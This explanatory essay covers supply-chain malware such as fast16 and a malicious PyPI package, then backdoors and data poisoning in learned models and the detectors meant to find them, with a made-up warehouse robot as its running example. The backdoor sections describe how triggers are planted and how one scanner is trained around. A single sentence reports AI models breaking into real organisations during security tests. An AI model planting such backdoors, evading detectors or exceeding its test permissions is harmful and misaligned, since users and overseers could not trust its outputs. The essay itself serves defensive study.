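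The package normally has almost 200,000 downloads a month, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. TechRadar estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded about 150 times, assuming an average of 287 downloads an hour. That matches the 31 minutes of the first release alone, and adding the second brings the total to nearly 190. Both estimates are rough because downloads vary over the day and an automated build system may download the same package many times.

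Quick discovery protected everyone who had not yet installed the package but did little for those who had, because the code took only a few seconds to send what it had collected in a single request. The attacker behind the Claude Code extension, by contrast, still had to log in to each computer after the extension had run, so taking the server offline at that point could still prevent harm.

A manufacturer can take advantage of this difference by waiting. If the robot's developers had accepted new releases of outside packages only after three days, they would have avoided both agent-framework releases, because other people would have found the problem in the meantime. But security fixes would also arrive three days late. The rule also works only if someone else is checking the releases, which is doubtful for an obscure package or for an altered version that goes to one customer.

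Nobody has explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect the attacker had access to an account with publishing rights. The second release supports this, because the attacker could still publish after PyPI had quarantined the first. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* adds that nobody had linked the attack to a known campaign.

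The consequences lasted far longer than 39 minutes. Microsoft closed the toolkit's source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. ETN also reports that attackers used another Microsoft Python package, Durable Task, to spread malware in May.

### What stolen access is good for

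Both incidents count as subversion, but neither was sabotage. The attackers wanted access and passwords, and there is no sign that they tried to make anything fail or give wrong results.

But access can be the first step towards sabotage. Suppose a programmer at the robot's manufacturer had installed agent-framework 1.26.1 on a computer that could publish updates for the fleet. The attacker would have received the password for publishing updates and could have used it or sold it to someone with a grudge against the manufacturer. The next robot update, published from the correct account, could then contain a threshold of 0.2 m.

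Build systems are especially useful to attackers. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request new access tokens "is itself a credential". Changing stored passwords after such an attack is therefore not enough. StepSecurity similarly warned that tokens already issued stay valid after a company replaces its stored secrets.

AI agents have also tampered with outside software themselves. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems.

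### Fast16 and the altered calculations

Some saboteurs want a system to keep running and give wrong answers. One example is fast16, malware that the security company SentinelOne first described publicly in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the malware's main components to July and August 2005. Such dates can be forged, but other details fit. The Hacker News points out that the malware checks for security software from Sygate, a company that Symantec bought in August 2005 and whose products it soon discontinued.

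Fast16 consisted of a carrier program and a driver, software that runs deep inside the operating system. The driver intercepted programs as Windows read them from disk and compared their code with a list of 101 patterns. When a pattern matched, the driver could replace instructions in the computer's memory. One replacement was a mathematical routine that rescaled some of the program's internal numbers, so the program went on calculating with the wrong values.

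The file on the disk remained as the software company had supplied it, so an inspector who compared it with an original copy on a clean computer would have found no difference. The inspector would have had to find the driver instead.

To work out what fast16 was for, SentinelOne's researchers searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of them, and those were programs for precise calculations in fields such as civil engineering and physics. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), published the following month, identified two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials, and explosions. Symantec found that fast16 interfered only with full-scale simulations of explosions, and only under conditions that point to research on nuclear weapons.

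This condition works like a backdoor trigger. An engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA on a car crash would have received the correct answer, and so would anyone who ran a small explosive simulation as a quick check.

The falsification also set in gradually. Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, found that the routine left values below a threshold unchanged and altered larger ones by a growing amount, so the curve had no sudden jump. Symantec doubts that the false results were always convincing, because the malware changed individual outputs. Other quantities that depended on those outputs may no longer have matched them, and an expert could have noticed.

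Someone may have noticed that something was wrong. The 101 patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software. One group for an older version seems to have been added after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version when they saw something odd, and that the attackers then extended fast16 to cover it. This assumes that the attackers added the groups in order. If Symantec is right, the users detected an error but blamed it on the software update and did not discover the tampering.

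### Why a second computer agreed

SentinelOne points out that repeating a calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed fast16. To prevent this, the carrier program copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network and installed the driver on them, so that they would produce the same wrong results.

How much this helps the saboteur depends on how many computers it reaches. Take an invented site with 20 computers, where an engineer gets a result on an infected one and repeats the calculation on another, chosen at random:

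| Infected computers | Chance that the second computer disagrees |
|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 100% |
| 10 of 20 | 53% |
| 19 of 20 | 5% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% |

If all 20 computers at the site are infected, the engineer can repeat the calculation on every one and will only become more confident in the wrong answer. Repeated checks are normally assumed to have independent errors. This is reasonable for a failing memory chip, which is unlikely to fail in the same way on two machines, but an attacker who has reached both machines can make them produce the same error.

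Fast16 did not install itself on a computer if it found any of 18 security products there. This kept it away from software that might detect it, but the computers it skipped would have given correct results, which a careful user might have compared with the falsified ones. SentinelOne thinks the list reflects the products that the operators expected to find at their targets. The operators apparently preferred the risk of a contradictory result to the risk of detection by a security product.

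Symantec also found that fast16 was designed to stay inside the target's network, which made outsiders less likely to come across it. A colleague at another institution, with a separate copy of the software, could therefore probably have exposed the false results. But people working on a secret weapon may not have been able to ask one.

### Twenty years without a public report

Someone uploaded the carrier program to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many virus scanners, in October 2016. When SentinelOne published its analysis nearly ten years later, only one scanner classified the file as malicious, and with limited confidence. SentinelOne's researchers had found the file while searching for early malware with a built-in interpreter for Lua, a small programming language. A file path left inside the program contained the name fast16, which they recognised from a leaked document.

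The carrier's Lua code was encrypted, but unlike the Gauss payload, it came with everything needed to decrypt it. The file probably escaped attention for so long because it looked like a routine Windows component and nobody had a reason to spend days on it. If so, fast16's ordinary appearance did more to conceal it than its hard-to-read code did.

More than twenty years passed between the date of Fast16's components and the first public analysis. That is an upper limit on the time to discovery, because the victims or their governments may have found the malware much earlier and kept quiet. Fast16 also cannot have been useful for that whole time, since its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later.

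Nobody has publicly proved who made fast16. The leaked document, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2017 with other material apparently taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 includes the words "nothing to see here". This suggests that operators were meant to leave it alone, which would make sense if it belonged to the NSA, another American agency or an ally. SentinelOne attributes the malware to a state but doesn't name one. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says the evidence indicates that it "may have been developed by the United States", and Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin".

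The target is uncertain too. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Zetter names Iran as the likely target. Nuclear experts who worked with her and Symantec call Iran "a credible target" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. Zetter writes that the false data were meant to convince engineers that their tests were failing. Symantec leaves open whether the simulations made a good design look bad, made a bad one look good, or produced confusing numbers, but it thinks fast16 would probably have delayed the work in any of these cases.

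### Stuxnet's false readings

Stuxnet also falsified information, but it did so to hide physical sabotage. It changed how the centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz ran, and showed the operators recorded readings from normal operation so that it had more time to do damage before they noticed. The false results fast16 produced were themselves the sabotage, so it did not need to damage any machines.

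This affects how long each kind of attack can last. Physical damage to a centrifuge is evidence that the attacker can't falsify, even if every screen in the control room looks normal. With a falsified simulation, there may be no such evidence until someone builds what it models. Even so, Stuxnet lasted for years. According to The Hacker News, Symantec revealed in 2013 that an early version had been active against Iran in November 2007, before Stuxnet became known in 2010.

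SentinelOne says that fast16 predates Stuxnet, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, by at least five years, counting from 2005 to 2010. But work on the early version of Stuxnet appears to have begun by November 2005, only months after the dates in fast16's components. Zetter therefore calls the two contemporaneous.

### Three changes to the robot

The same differences appear in the warehouse. Imagine three altered updates for the robots. In one, the control program crashes. In another, the speed limit near people is 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5. In the last, the preprocessing code makes every distance 3% too large. The times below are rough guesses for this invented robot:

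| Change | What the staff see | Check that would reveal it | Likely time until someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | Robots stand still | None needed | Minutes |
| Limit of 0.8 m/s near people | Robots pass people somewhat faster | Comparing recorded speeds with the specification | A day to several weeks |
| Distances 3% too large | Nothing unusual | Measuring distances without the robot | Months, or never |

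The staff would notice a crash at once, but they might take it for an ordinary bug and reinstall the previous version without investigating further. The effect would have lasted only an hour, but the tampering would remain undiscovered. Similarly, fast16's users may have gone back to an older version of their software without finding the cause.

With the higher speed limit, a robot covers two metres beside a worker in 2.5 seconds instead of 4, and people might get used to that. But the robot's own records would contain entries such as 0.8 m/s with a person 1.5 m away, and a simple program could find the problem by comparing these with the specification every night.

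The same nightly check would miss the wrong distance. When a person stands 1.95 m away, the altered code records 2.01 m, and the cap correctly allows 2.0 m/s at 2.01 m. The entries are consistent with each other because the error enters before the robot records anything. Comparing two robots doesn't help either if both have installed the update, because both would make the same error, as the computers at fast16's target did.

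An inspector can find the error with a tape measure, but may need more than one reading. Suppose the scanner's readings normally scatter by about 5 cm (one standard deviation). If a target exactly 2 m away gives a reading of about 2.06 m, the 6 cm difference could easily be chance. The average of 25 readings scatters by only 1 cm, so if it is still 6 cm too high, the scanner or its software is wrong. Obfuscation would not delay this result, because the inspector doesn't need to understand any code to get it, but it would delay finding out where the 3% error comes from and whether somebody put it there.

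The saboteur gains little from such a small error. If the robot brakes at 1.2 m/s², it needs 1.56 m to slow from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s. With correct distances, it reaches the lower speed 44 cm before a person who is standing still. With distances 3% too large, it starts braking 6 cm later, and the gap is still 38 cm. The saboteur would have to make distances 25% too large to remove nearly all of that gap, and a single measurement at 2 m would then be off by half a metre.

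So a generous safety margin also makes subtle tampering less useful, because an error large enough to do much harm is easy to measure. Fast16's targets probably had no such protection, because they ran their simulations to learn numbers they did not already know and had no independent measurement to check the results against.

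## Tampering with the learned model

Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera as well as a laser scanner. A learned model, the person detector, marks the people in each camera image, and the preprocessing code looks up their distances in the scan. If the detector misses the only person nearby, the speed cap treats the aisle as empty.

### Weights are hard to read without obfuscation

The detector is a file of perhaps ten million numbers. The program that uses them is short and readable, and mostly multiplies and adds. The numbers hold everything the detector has learned, but they have no names or comments, and usually no single number stands for an arm or a face. Training produced them through many small adjustments that reduced errors on the training pictures, and nothing in that process favours a tidy layout. Obfuscated code started as a readable program, which a deobfuscator can try to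 recover, but a trained model never had a readable version.

A hypothetical one-layer detector that checks an aisle for people shows how tampering can be hidden among the weights. The detector multiplies each of a million image values, all either +1 or −1, by a weight of about 0.001 and adds the results. Images with a person score about +5, and images without one score about −5. An adversary picks a secret pattern of a million plus and minus signs and shifts every weight by 0.0001 in the direction opposite to the pattern. On ordinary images these shifts mostly cancel out, and the score moves by about 0.1. But if someone adds the secret pattern to an image at a tenth of normal contrast, the shifts all lower the score, by a total of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10. An image with a person that scored +5 now scores −5, and the detector reports that the aisle is empty.

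Unlike the sabotaged speed cap, which contained one wrong number (0.2), this detector contains a million slightly wrong numbers. None of them is suspicious, because 0.0011 is as ordinary a weight as 0.0010. Comparing the file with an untampered copy would reveal the change, but no such copy exists if the adversary tampered during training. Banerjee and Aarne similarly note that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

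### Five points of entry

| Point of entry | What the adversary changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or their labels | Publishing material that the developer collects, or a job labelling it |
| Training | The training program, its settings or its random numbers | Running the training, or an account that can |
| Weights | The finished numbers | Write access to the file, or to the site that distributes it |
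| Model file | Code that runs when a program loads the file | Publishing a model that others download |
| Compiler or hardware | How the computer carries out the model | Control of the compiler or chip, or a program on the same machine |

Poisoning the training data takes the least access. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get round the model's safety rules. Someone hired to label pictures for the person detector could mark people in a certain patterned vest as background.

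An adversary who can edit the finished weights may need to change very few of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a backdoor attack called TrojFM that altered about 0.00002% of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter language model. The backdoor worked in at least 93% of attempts.

Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* explains that files in pickle, a common Python format, can contain instructions that Python runs as it loads the file, even if the victim never uses the model. Inspectors can look for such code as they would in any program, and developers can avoid the problem by using formats such as safetensors, which store the model's numbers without any code.

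SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes MaleficNet, a method that hides a malicious program in a model's weights with little or no loss of performance. The malware scanners that MaleficNet's developers tried did not detect the hidden program. But weights do not run by themselves, so another program has to extract the malware and start it, and defenders can look for that program.

Compilers and hardware can change a model's behaviour after training. A compiler usually translates the model into instructions for the robot's chip, and a corrupted compiler could add a test for a trigger to those instructions without changing the weights. Memory faults can change the weights as the model runs. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably overwhelm every other value in the calculation. Such flips occur by chance,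 but researchers have also caused them by reading neighbouring memory cells very rapidly, an attack called Rowhammer. The file on the disk remains correct, as it did with fast16.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text to poison a model, which made large models seem safer because they train on more of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

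Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. If the largest model had needed the same share as the 600-million-parameter model, the attacker would have had to supply about 5,400 documents.

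The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they further trained a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and easy for people to notice, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a much larger model secretly send out data. Banerjee and Aarne read it as a sign that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them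 past the developer's filters. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. None of their models processed images, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many samples it would take to poison the person detector.

### A trigger that testing cannot find

An adversary who runs the whole training can do more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that orders a model for judging loan applications from an outside company and tests it on delivery. The robot's manufacturer might order its person detector in the same way. In one construction, the dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

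1. Train an honest detector.
2. Create a secret key and a public key for digital signatures, as a manufacturer does to sign its updates.
3. Reserve some places in the input for a signature, such as the lowest brightness bits of certain pixels.
4. Add a checking routine with the public key to the network. If the reserved places contain a valid signature of the rest of the image, the model gives the answer the trainer has chosen. Otherwise it gives the honest answer.
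5. Deliver the combined network and keep the secret key.

To use the backdoor, the trainer signs an image and writes the signature into the reserved places. A 512-bit signature plus one bit for the chosen answer changes at most 513 of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 × 480 image, each by a single brightness step.

A backdoor triggered by a secret checksum would pass the bank's tests just as well, because a given image has only a 2⁻⁵¹² chance of satisfying a 512-bit checksum. But anyone who examined the network could learn the checksum and use the backdoor too. A signature avoids this because the network contains only the public key, which is enough to verify a signature but not to produce one. The private key is not in the file, just as the key to the Gauss payload was not.

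Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one image on which the honest and backdoored models give different answers, even by studying the backdoored model's weights. Seeing the trainer use the backdoor many times doesn't help an observer use it on a new image. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

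However, the construction doesn't hide the checking routine, so an inspector who studies the weights may recognise it and reject the model without finding a working trigger.

This kind of backdoor would also be easier to trigger in a bank's loan model than in a warehouse robot. A loan applicant can choose the last digits of the requested amount, but a person in front of a robot cannot set the lowest brightness bits of its camera image, which sensor noise changes from frame to frame. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile. The adversary would probably have to alter the image inside the robot, and anyone who can do that can erase the person from the image without using the backdoor.

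### A trigger that reading cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. This works for a special kind of model, which learns from random features. Such a model computes

answer = sign of [ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)) ]

where x is the input. The trainer draws the g's and b's at random and never adjusts them. Only the w's come from training.

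The dishonest trainer follows this procedure with the agreed data, except that it rigs the random numbers. It draws the g's so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If three terms of the sum were 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, they become −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5. The total changes from 0.7 to −0.7, and the answer flips from "person" to "no person".

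The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the secret pattern. Telling them apart efficiently would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers base some encryption on the same lattice problems because they expect it to withstand even quantum computers. A similar construction for another simple type of network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

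The client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent that, the client would have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The trainer activates it by adding the same pattern every time, so anyone who obtains one image before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the pattern and use the backdoor at will.

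*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises the more serious objection that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find even smaller changes that fool the cosine model. If so, the trainer gains no special power from the backdoor, and the client should have worried about the model anyway.

The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose random part stays fixed during training, whereas developers of modern image and language models train all or most of the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

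### Later constructions and their conditions

Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that simply adding indistinguishability obfuscation to the signature backdoor would hide it from someone with the weights. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) found a way to use it by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models after training. An inspector then sees an obfuscated model either way and cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. The method extends to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. A manufacturer can also refuse obfuscated models, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to deliver one.

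Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and hides the backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. The backdoor makes the model treat two very different inputs as nearly identical. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest trainer chooses a pair first and then draws the random first layer to fit it, so the finished model looks almost the same as an honestly trained one. The construction works only if the first layer is random, stays fixed and compresses its input, and the other layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

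The work closest to the person detector is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which starts from a normally trained image classifier. The attacker leaves the part that extracts image features unchanged, adds a faint signal to the later layers, and covers the signal with random noise. Finding the signal in the weights is at least as hard as sparse PCA. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, so an inspector may be able to detect the noise, and the supplier would need an innocent explanation for it.

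| Construction | Hidden from | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Testing | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Testing and reading | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | One hidden layer, random and fixed |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Testing and reading | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Models that developers obfuscate after training |
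| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Reading | Sparse PCA is hard | Trained image classifiers with added noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Testing and reading, even with unlimited computing | None for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping others from using it | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer |

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

In all these constructions the adversary tampers with the random numbers, the weights or the network itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues with a short proof that someone who can only poison training examples is in a weaker position. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. The training procedure can then learn that rule from 10,000 examples, so a defender who collects as many labelled examples can run the same procedure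 and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complicated to learn, the attacker cannot install it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's model recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and a defender's model with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all the numbers through a secret formula, both scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

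The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko obtained usable examples of fairly simple triggers with an existing search tool, but the tool mostly failed when the trigger was a combination of ten phrases. An inspector checking a new model has no examples, unlike an investigator with records of an attack, who may have plenty.

### Scanning language models

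Inspectors therefore need ways to find a backdoor without examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. The scanner has the suspect model produce text without a prompt, because the model may repeat fragments of its poisoned training examples. It then checks whether any fragment draws the model's attention abnormally, as triggers tend to do. According to Khilar, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

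An absence of false alarms means little unless the test includes many clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have a 35% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of ten clean models. If a company used such a scanner on 1,000 downloaded models, one of them backdoored, it would have to investigate about 100 false alarms to find that one.

The scanner also depends on the model being able to repeat its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was the topic of obsessive interest in Harry Potter or similar fiction. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to that topic.

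Khilar's method analyzes a suspect model, which somebody has trained further from an original, without running it. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference affects the way the model processes each of about 49,000 word fragments. The raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean versions of the same model give similar rankings, so Khilar compares each score with those from a few clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked fragment was "ledger".

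This worked for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and an improved version for detecting backdoors flagged none of six clean models. But Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the method by including its score in training and penalising high values. The backdoor then still works every time, and the method recovers none of eight triggers. Scanners that read weights can also become less accurate as models get larger. In earlier research that Khilar cites, one such scanner distinguished backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its score fell to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing.

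A scanner may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases seldom activated theirs, so whether a scanner can work without the exact trigger depends on the attack.

Defenders can also look for triggers while a model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small draft model to guess the next words, which the main model then accepts or rejects. When a trigger makes the main model behave oddly, it rejects more guesses. In the main experiments, this method missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. False alarms came mostly from requests with short answers. If the draft model has the same backdoor, however, both models produce the same malicious answer, just as the computers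 infected with fast16 produced the same wrong results.

Other detectors examine the model's internal signals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that two common detectors of this type did well on a simple trigger but performed close to chance when the trigger depended on context. Its own method, which does not rely on patterns in those signals, was nearly perfect on both. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a backdoor that makes them switch language after a trigger. It identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the signals that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

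### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to disable any backdoor it might have. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to several copies of each input, running the model on each copy, and averaging the answers. A trigger much smaller than the noise no longer affects the result. More noise blocks larger triggers but also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it. For the person detector, this method might neutralise changes to the lowest brightness bits. It would not help against a patterned vest, because noise strong enough to hide the vest would probably hide the person too.

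Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can modify any network so that its answers stay the same and standard further training doesn't change it at all. An owner who notices that training has no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

Kaneko mentions later work by Goldwasser and others on "oblivious defence", which removes backdoors without detecting them. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to be linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and the supplier's model is right on 99% of inputs. To get the answer for a suspicious x, the owner picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If x + r and r each look like ordinary random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the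 procedure with new r's makes an error very unlikely. The owner never learns whether x contained a trigger. However, recognising people is not a linear problem, and the correct answer for a camera image combined with a random picture cannot be used to work out the correct answer for the original image.

### Whether time helps the inspector

An analyst with enough time can usually work out what obfuscated code does, because the code contains everything needed to understand it. Whether this is also true of the person detector depends on how the adversary got in.

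If someone poisoned the labels, Kaneko's argument applies and the trigger is hidden only for a while. The manufacturer could learn the rule behind it after collecting enough pictures of people the detector missed, which is a good reason to store the camera images from every near miss. But there may be no such pictures until somebody uses the trigger, so it could stay hidden for years.

Hiding a backdoor may do more than delay its discovery if the company that trained the detector planted it. Next year's AI model may be able to read code that today's can't, but if the cryptographic assumptions are true, finding the backdoor in some learned models would take a mathematical breakthrough, because detection requires solving sparse PCA or a lattice problem. The existing proofs don't cover an ordinary deep detector, trained in all its layers and delivered without added noise. Its backdoors may still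 be hard to find, and no current scanner is guaranteed to find them.

The manufacturer can instead make safety depend less on the detector. If the robot slows down for anything the laser scanner measures within 2 m, it slows down even for a person the detector misses. But it also slows down for shelves. A 30 m aisle with shelves on both sides takes 15 seconds at 2.0 m/s and a minute at 0.5 m/s. Exempting the shelves on a stored map would recover most of the lost time, but the map would have to be protected from tampering.

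## Reviewing code that is hard to read

If the robot's safety depends on a laser scanner and a three-line speed cap instead of the learned person detector, someone still has to read those three lines and reread them after every update. In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into the product. The review can fail because the code is obfuscated, because there is too much of it, or because a fault is easy to miss even in clear code.

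### What a reviewer needs from code

To approve the speed cap, a reviewer has to know its purpose, its behaviour and the conditions it depends on. The cap is meant to slow the robot down near people, and it returns at most 0.5 if the distance is 2.0 m or less. It works only if the scanner delivers a reading and the planner never proposes a negative speed, and neither condition appears in the code.

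Obfuscation first hides what the code is meant to do, because most of that information is in names and comments. A reviewer with enough time or a good tool can work out what the code actually does, but still needs the specification to find out whether a threshold should be 2.0 m or 0.2 m.

Even when each change is clear, a reviewer with forty to approve in a day will probably check only that each one roughly matches its title. The reviewer is least likely to check a change's limits, because finding them means reading other parts of the program.

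A subtle fault makes code behave slightly differently from what was intended, and a reassuring name such as `safe_speed` makes the difference easier to miss. A reviewer can ask a colleague who wrote the code what a line is for, but someone who submits code written by an AI model may not know.

### More code than people can read

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But reviewers' workload still depends on quantity, because useless lines take as long to read as useful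 ones.

Those are a company's figures about its own product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had access to the records of a mid-sized software company and followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change, which colleagues normally review before merging it.)

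| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changed lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised a given developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled twice as many. Since the typical pull request also grew, each reviewer may have faced about 3.5 times as many lines.

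The change is larger in absolute numbers than in percentages. For every 100 pull requests the company produced at the start, about 11 had no human review. Where it had produced 100, it later produced 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase. Reviewers also wrote comments on more pull requests, up from about 39 to 65.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary bugs. But it is weak evidence about sabotage, because people reverse a change only after noticing that something is wrong. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

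*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. But the review rate for changes by the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

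*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at another sample of open-source projects and found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Projects also approved these changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. For security, contributors with little ownership should get more scrutiny than core members, because an outside adversary would start with no ownership.

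### How often people find a planted fault

A reviewer who reads the code may still miss the fault. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of unobfuscated Java code for managing employees' holidays. In one version, a user could insert commands into a database query, an attack many textbooks describe. Of the 80 people who reviewed this version, 52 (65%) found the fault. The other version accepted a negative amount, which benefited the user, and only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found that fault.

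The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, and those who had missed it could look again. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the database fault found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the fault that let a negative amount through did. About two thirds of all the participants who reviewed the code with the negative-amount fault never found it. The robot's speed cap has the same kind of fault, because it lets a proposed speed of −3.0 m/s through.

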